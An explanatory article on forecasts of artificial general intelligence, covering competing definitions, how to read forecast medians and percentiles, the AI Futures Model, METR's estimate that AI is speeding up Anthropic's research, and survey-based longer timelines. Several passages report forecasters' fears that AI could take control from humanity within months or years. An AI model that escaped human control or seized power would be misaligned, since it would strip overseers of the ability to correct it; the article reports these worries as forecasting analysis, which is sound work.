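# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence: when it is expected, why it is being built, and how reliable the forecasts have been

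## What an AGI forecast predicts and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, in a 1997 paper on military technologies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The date of AGI's arrival used to be a speculative question, but governments, investors and AI companies now plan around it. Published estimates range from 2027 to after 2100.

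Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training and the same data often differ widely even when they share a definition. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked.) But a good part of the spread arises because forecasters are predicting the dates of different events, or because reporters pick different numbers from the same forecast. Readers can identify those cases before taking a side.

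### Four meanings of AGI

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish in the main AI venues when they expect high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reproduces the full definition, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". AI Impacts asks respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". This is a high bar, because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring as well as desk work, and a machine that did everything better than people but cost ten times their wage would not qualify.

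In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are 56 years apart, though the wording of the questions is probably part of the reason.

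HLMI also has an older, less demanding definition. In a 2012–13 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues at one point mistakenly attach that definition to the results of Grace and colleagues, who used a much stricter one. Newspapers are likely to make the same mistake, since even specialists do.

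*Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It grades a system on how well it performs and on how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI", which matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They place the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging",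 and the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed measuring progress with tests of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. They would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education and take the same tests, rather than, as before, with people skilled at the task. They concede that good tests are scarce for several of the faculties, including learning and attention, so nobody can yet measure all ten.

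*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and draws its measure from tests that psychologists already use on people. It scores ten abilities worth 10% each, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. AGI corresponds to a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

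GPT-5's total of 57% combines very uneven scores. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but, like GPT-4, zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that one gap cannot score above 90%, however well it does elsewhere. The total also doesn't show how long the remaining 43 points will take, which could be one year or thirty. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

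The fourth definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its early backer, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology, so someone had to be able to tell when it had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the attempts to settle how. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a profit test, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow product could have passed this test if it sold well enough.

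In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that a clear definition, the panel's criteria and the names of its members were missing.

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer appears to include any test of AGI. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. This is a natural inference, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it isn't confirmed. The sentence in the charter remains as a statement of purpose.

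Most forecasters set their own threshold for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the strictest. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines AGI as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also forecasts when an earlier milestone will arrive, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is AI so good at AI research that a company would prefer it to the best human team working without AI.

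The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and also too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Even with the skill level fixed, a date can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in common products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect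 on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The length of the gap also has to be forecast. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. But law or strategy could keep a finished system inside the company for some time. *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's account of his own forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, separately estimates this "diffusion gap", defined as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

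The definitions refer to different points on this path. HLMI requires only feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale at a tolerable price, so it should arrive later than the first laboratory system with the same skill.

"Timelines", the usual word for such forecasts, covers an even wider range of events. In November 2026 the newsletter thezvi listed some of them, including the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. One statement it quoted, by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, gives two different timelines. He moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. He also worried that humanity might lose control of its future "within 3-12 months", but that was not his date for AGI.

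### Reading the numbers

A full forecast gives a probability for every date. Here is an invented one, by a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 who is sure that AGI will come by 2100.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 9% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
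| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 19% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 90% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median is 2033, the year when the running total passes 50%. The mean, the average of the years weighted by probability, is about 2040 if one spreads the chances evenly within the long periods at the bottom.

So "forecaster's most likely date for AGI is 2028", "even odds of AGI by 2033" and "AGI expected in 2040" are all accurate headlines about one person's opinion on one day. The 2028 headline misleads most, because this forecaster gives an 82% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. The 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which the chance of AGI reaches 10% and 90%, fall in 2028 and 2060. Unlike a single year, that range shows how unsure the forecaster is.

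The three numbers differ because the curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late. According to a comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog, the slow cases also stretch out in the group's own model because growth in computing power and human research labour slows the further ahead one projects. Careful forecasters quote medians because the mean is very sensitive to this tail. Moving the last 10% in the table a century later would move the mean to 2050 but leave the median unchanged. If the forecaster thought that 10% was "never", the mean would be undefined.

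A group's median forecast depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues had each respondent give three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the 50% date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the answer of the middle panellist. The low percentiles are also worth checking. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the averaged curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% in 2047.

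Some forecasts assume that certain conditions hold. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption" when they date HLMI. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, in a passage that thezvi quotes, expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To work out how likely the predicted event is overall, a reader also has to estimate the chance that the condition holds. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. That reader should put the overall chance at two-thirds of 60%, or 40%.

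The Forecasting Research Institute's result of April–May 2026 is easy to misreport for the same reason. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% and by 2065 about 60%, and even odds come somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, as the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

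### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, who know the technology but have no particular training in prediction. Forecasting panels and sites, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus, draw on people who practise prediction. These include superforecasters, whom organisers select for their accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. Modellers such as the AI Futures Project specify how computing power, research labour and AI's own contribution to research feed into progress, and calculate dates from that. Leaders of AI companies also make forecasts. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, but, as 80,000 Hours points out, they also have funds to raise and rarely define what they are predicting.

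Two measures recur in these arguments. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its points have no meaning outside the index, so it helps to show how fast models are improving but not how far they are from AGI. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI.

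People who weigh this material hold roughly three views. Some, now including the AI Futures Project's forecasters, think AGI is likely within a few years. Others expect it in the 2030s or later, as the dates from the AI Impacts survey (2042) and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (2050) suggest. Still others hold that present methods will not produce AGI, or that "when will AGI arrive?" is a bad question because the term does not refer to a definite event.

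## The view that AGI is likely within a few years

The people who expect AGI soonest include Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who thinks AI companies should pause before building it. Most of them argue that AI systems improve along a measurable trend that can be extrapolated, and that these systems can learn to do AI research. Once AI does this research better than people, they argue, progress will speed up and AI will quickly gain the abilities it still lacks.

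### The argument

The case starts from measurements of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results outside the data used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

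Critics have offered many reasons to expect this trend to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is unimpressed by most of them. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) he describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". The two exceptions he makes are that today's systems don't keep learning from experience as people do, and that they need far more examples to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo thinks both gaps could close within a few years, but he wouldn't be much surprised if progress so far had closed only a small part of them.

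AI could take over its own development while it was still bad at many other jobs. A researcher at an AI company writes code, runs experiments on the company's computers and decides from the results what to try next, none of which requires physical labor. A computer can also check the results of much of this work (a program runs or crashes, a test score rises or falls), which makes it easier to train an AI system to do it.

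Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, thinks fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Algorithmic progress means better methods, as opposed to more chips, and the Transformer is the nearly ten-year-old design behind today's language models. Christiano concedes that the evidence is uncertain. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and even the best researchers need computing power to run experiments. But he thinks automated research could be fast enough to overcome both obstacles.

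This step also gives believers an answer to the common objection that AI systems still lack important abilities. Hassabis said in April 2026 that they still need to learn continuously, remember better and reason more consistently, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Someone who accepts the argument can agree and still expect AGI soon, because these are research problems that an automated researcher would work on.

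### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project published a quantitative version of the argument, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and has revised it since. The model simulates software research at a leading AI company many times, using different values for the uncertain quantities each time, and produces a spread of dates. Some of those values come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

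The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the length of task they thought an AC would have to manage. They adjusted the trend downward if growth in investment or chip supply slowed, and upward as AI helped with the research. They also made each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, because an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

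Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder (AC) needs. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his own estimate by two-thirds, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that they prefer. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so they track the uplift minus one and assume that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

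months until AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and got an average of 4x. Starting at 1.2x gives May 2029 and starting at 4x gives September 2027, a difference of less than two years. The doubling time matters about as much. Kokotajlo based it largely on seven months of Anthropic's staff surveys, and if the true figure were ten months, his forecast for AC would move to early 2030.

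The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Their personal forecasts still differed. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the AC was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Human researchers would still be needed after an AC arrived. The AC could write the code for an experiment very quickly, but the company could still run only as many experiments as its chips allowed. Progress would then depend heavily on research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, SAR arrives when AI systems' research taste matches that of the best human researchers. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research as a whole, how good the AI systems' taste already is when the AC arrives, and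 how quickly that taste improves with further research.

From SAR onwards, AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but each new improvement also takes more research than the one before. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, every doubling of ability takes less time than the last. In an invented example where the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, ten doublings take two and a half years. If each one takes a quarter longer instead, they take 22 years.

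In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) within months. In others, the process fizzles out until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025 Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following the AC within one year and a 60% chance of following it within three.

TED-AI, the project's equivalent of AGI, comes somewhere along this path, and its date is less certain than SAR's. The model simulates skill at AI research and then converts it into skill at law, medicine and everything else. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this conversion is very rough. Kokotajlo also doesn't much trust the model's date for automation, and he trusts its estimate of the speed of progress afterward even less.

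### The forecast of 10 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors now think an automated AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down by much. They put the chance of TED-AI, which is AGI in their sense, arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

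They calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with the settings chosen by Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest. If METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a company automates its own research.

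To progress 1.7 times as fast, a company must make its staff much more than 1.7 times as productive, because computing power limits how much of their extra work turns into better models. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company's progress had only doubled.

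Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of research taste | Progress continues at its recent, faster rate, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the parameters |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
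| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has so far | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | Each extra point multiplies the uplift by more than the last did, and this effect grows in a straight line | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating, without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
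| AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | METR's estimate is right, and automation speeds up research further | February 2027 |
| The same, restricted also to a 1.2x effect in May 2026 | AI's contribution has grown more gradually | Later than February 2027 |

Three of these methods (the straight line, labour uplift and automation levels) leave out any further speed-up from automating AI research. If that speed-up happens, their dates are too late.

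But the agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the data comes from a single company. Two of the methods use employees' estimates of their own speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues suspect may be too high.

The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. The forecasters got it by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which under Kokotajlo's August settings meant discarding nearly all of them. The model had given such a result less than a 4% chance, so the model could be wrong, or the estimate could be. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3x. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They published in a hurry because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

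### What others in this group predict

Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reported this on 21 October, citing a Wall Street Journal profile, and gave his previous estimate as three to five years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a test that a system could fail even if it could automate most office work. In the version given by The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Exame's version, the system starts from the knowledge of 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

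Hassabis's public statements may deserve slightly less weight. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. That means by January 2028 at the latest. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. This is Amodei's term for systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks.

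Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, examined that prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He could not tell from Anthropic's statements whether the company thought AGI by then was more likely than not, and he expected the prediction to prove clearly false by the middle of 2027. But he wrote this well before METR's report. He thought then that AI might double the speed of research engineering by early 2027, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress is already twice as fast. Amodei has also called for all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily, which would push these dates back.

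The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, and that the company says it is "making strong progress". This is a target rather than a forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced it in October 2025, when Pachocki also said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports a prediction that Christiano attributed to OpenAI in September 2026, that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, which is also by March 2028. The target and this prediction both concern the automation of research, so they are closer to SAR than to AGI.

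In September Christiano's own forecast for automated research ranged from several months to several years. Two months later he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down, as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He meant AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything", a higher bar than TED-AI, so his forecast is not far from the AI Futures Project's. He still thinks it more likely than not that no such system will exist in November 2027. He had changed his mind that autumn because of METR's report and how well AI systems now do research in mathematics and computer science.

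That month, Christiano also told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Like Lifland's worry about the next 3–12 months, this forecast is about loss of control and gives no date for AGI.

Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively" she means that this extrapolates a trend without considering what might change it, so it is not her forecast. She makes a firmer claim about the present, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set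 that threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If developers did nothing to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He accepts METR's finding and thinks his colleagues should have expected it, since people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. But he doubts that the date can be predicted precisely, because past observations are noisy and, when progress is exponential, a small error in the estimated acceleration can move the date a long way. He thinks some forecasters have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility.

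### Where the case is most exposed

The case for 2027 depends most on the premise that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal and that this effect will keep growing. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest reason for their revision. Without the report, their forecasts would be something like those they made in August, when Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029 and Lifland's median was about 2030. Those timelines are still short, but they leave two or three more years to prepare.

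Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this premise. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. OpenAI has since published research on its own models, using data that Mother Jones considers richer. That research found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The argument could still hold, because it needs only one company to reach the point where AI research accelerates itself. But Anthropic is so far the only company for which anyone has reported a doubling, and it has not published most of the evidence.

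## The view that AGI is more likely in the 2030s or later

Most surveys and forecasting panels place the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between the early 2030s and the middle of the century. The forecasters generally accept that AI is improving fast, but many think the abilities it still lacks will be slow to develop. Some are also forecasting a milestone that is harder to reach than the AI Futures Project's.

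### Four rounds of the same survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times. For the 2016 round and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, her team wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added four more venues.

| Round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds that machines could do every occupation | Years between the two |
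|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2016, surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. By the end of 2024, the estimate had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Adding four venues to the survey's original two doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from both groups had similar views.

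The researchers were less consistent about particular skills. Between 2022 and 2023 their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This is partly because the researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a large shift. More strangely, compared with 2016, their forecast for HLMI was earlier, but their forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks from that round were later.

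The date 2042 is also not especially early compared with older surveys. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report that the people they surveyed in 2012–13 gave a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by around 2040–2050, though that milestone was easier.

The answers were also widely spread, which a single median does not show. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The error band around the survey's own HLMI curve narrowed in 2023 only because more people answered. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents' answers had not moved closer together.

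### "Every task" and "every occupation"

In every round, the respondents put the automation of all occupations at least half a century after HLMI. The two dates in each row of the table should be close together, because a job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also take over every job.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent a question about only one of the two events, as a LessWrong post on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for the automation of all occupations. Random groups of that size should hold much the same opinions, so the gap between their forecasts must come from the questions.

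Sarma and colleagues say that automating all occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date. But AI Impacts told both groups to judge only feasibility.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who feared a war or a ban on AI research would therefore give a later date for occupations, but would have to think such a disruption very likely for it to move their median by seventy years.

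The order of the questions may have mattered more. People in the occupations group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Their estimate for all jobs came after that, and it could hardly be earlier than the one they had just given for such a hard job. The HLMI group did no such exercise and may have pictured a system that was very good at ordinary tasks. Grace meant "task" to cover whole occupations, but this isn't explicit in the definition.

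80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. It also suggests they may not have thought carefully about the questions.

The two halves of the survey give very different forecasts for AI research. In 2023 the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. The HLMI group gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task, including AI research, by 2047. Lifland and his co-authors now expect an automated researcher in 2027. That is about 20 years earlier than the HLMI group's forecast, and the gap is far larger when measured against the answers about an AI researcher's job.

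A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the others gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group gave it the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. Even the second group's 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the researchers' timelines had shortened. But the 17-year difference caused by the form of the question is much larger than the five-year difference between the 2023 and 2024 results.

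### The panel of the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts instead of writing to every author at a conference. Its first report on the project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute surveys them every month and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

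In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median year, if it does come, was 2050. Their answers imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, but their median year was 2047.

Three invented panellists show how far off such figures can be when they combine the medians of separate questions:

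| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' overall chances is 25%. With some other sets of answers, the product would be lower than the median of the overall chances.

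The wording also leaves some doubt about which event the panellists were forecasting. They were forecasting when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first system qualifies, since somebody has to compare it with leading professionals in every desk-based occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives two versions of its definition. The main text of its announcement requires a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires one that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", so a panellist who had the footnote in mind was forecasting a harder event.

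The panel expects AGI late even though it expects highly capable AI much sooner. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between a system that can usually do a day's programming work and AGI, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect only a few.

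The institute also asked the experts how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. This adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI.

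The next round, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI rather than the date of AGI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

### Metaculus and other forecasters

The Metaculus question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 they averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. According to Grace and colleagues, it fell to 2039 in 2023 and to 2031 in 2025. It then moved about two years later.

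Other groups have also used the Metaculus definition, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release explains part of this 18-year difference, since Samotsvety's own 2022 forecast was also later. The rest could be because people who study AI closely come to expect AGI sooner, or because people who already expect it soon are more likely to study AI. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

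### Why they expect a longer wait

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, but his own median forecast is later. He gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AI is already intelligent enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics questions that most office workers couldn't. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their present rate, he expects AI to reach human level near the early end of his range. His later dates allow for obstacles that the trend doesn't show.

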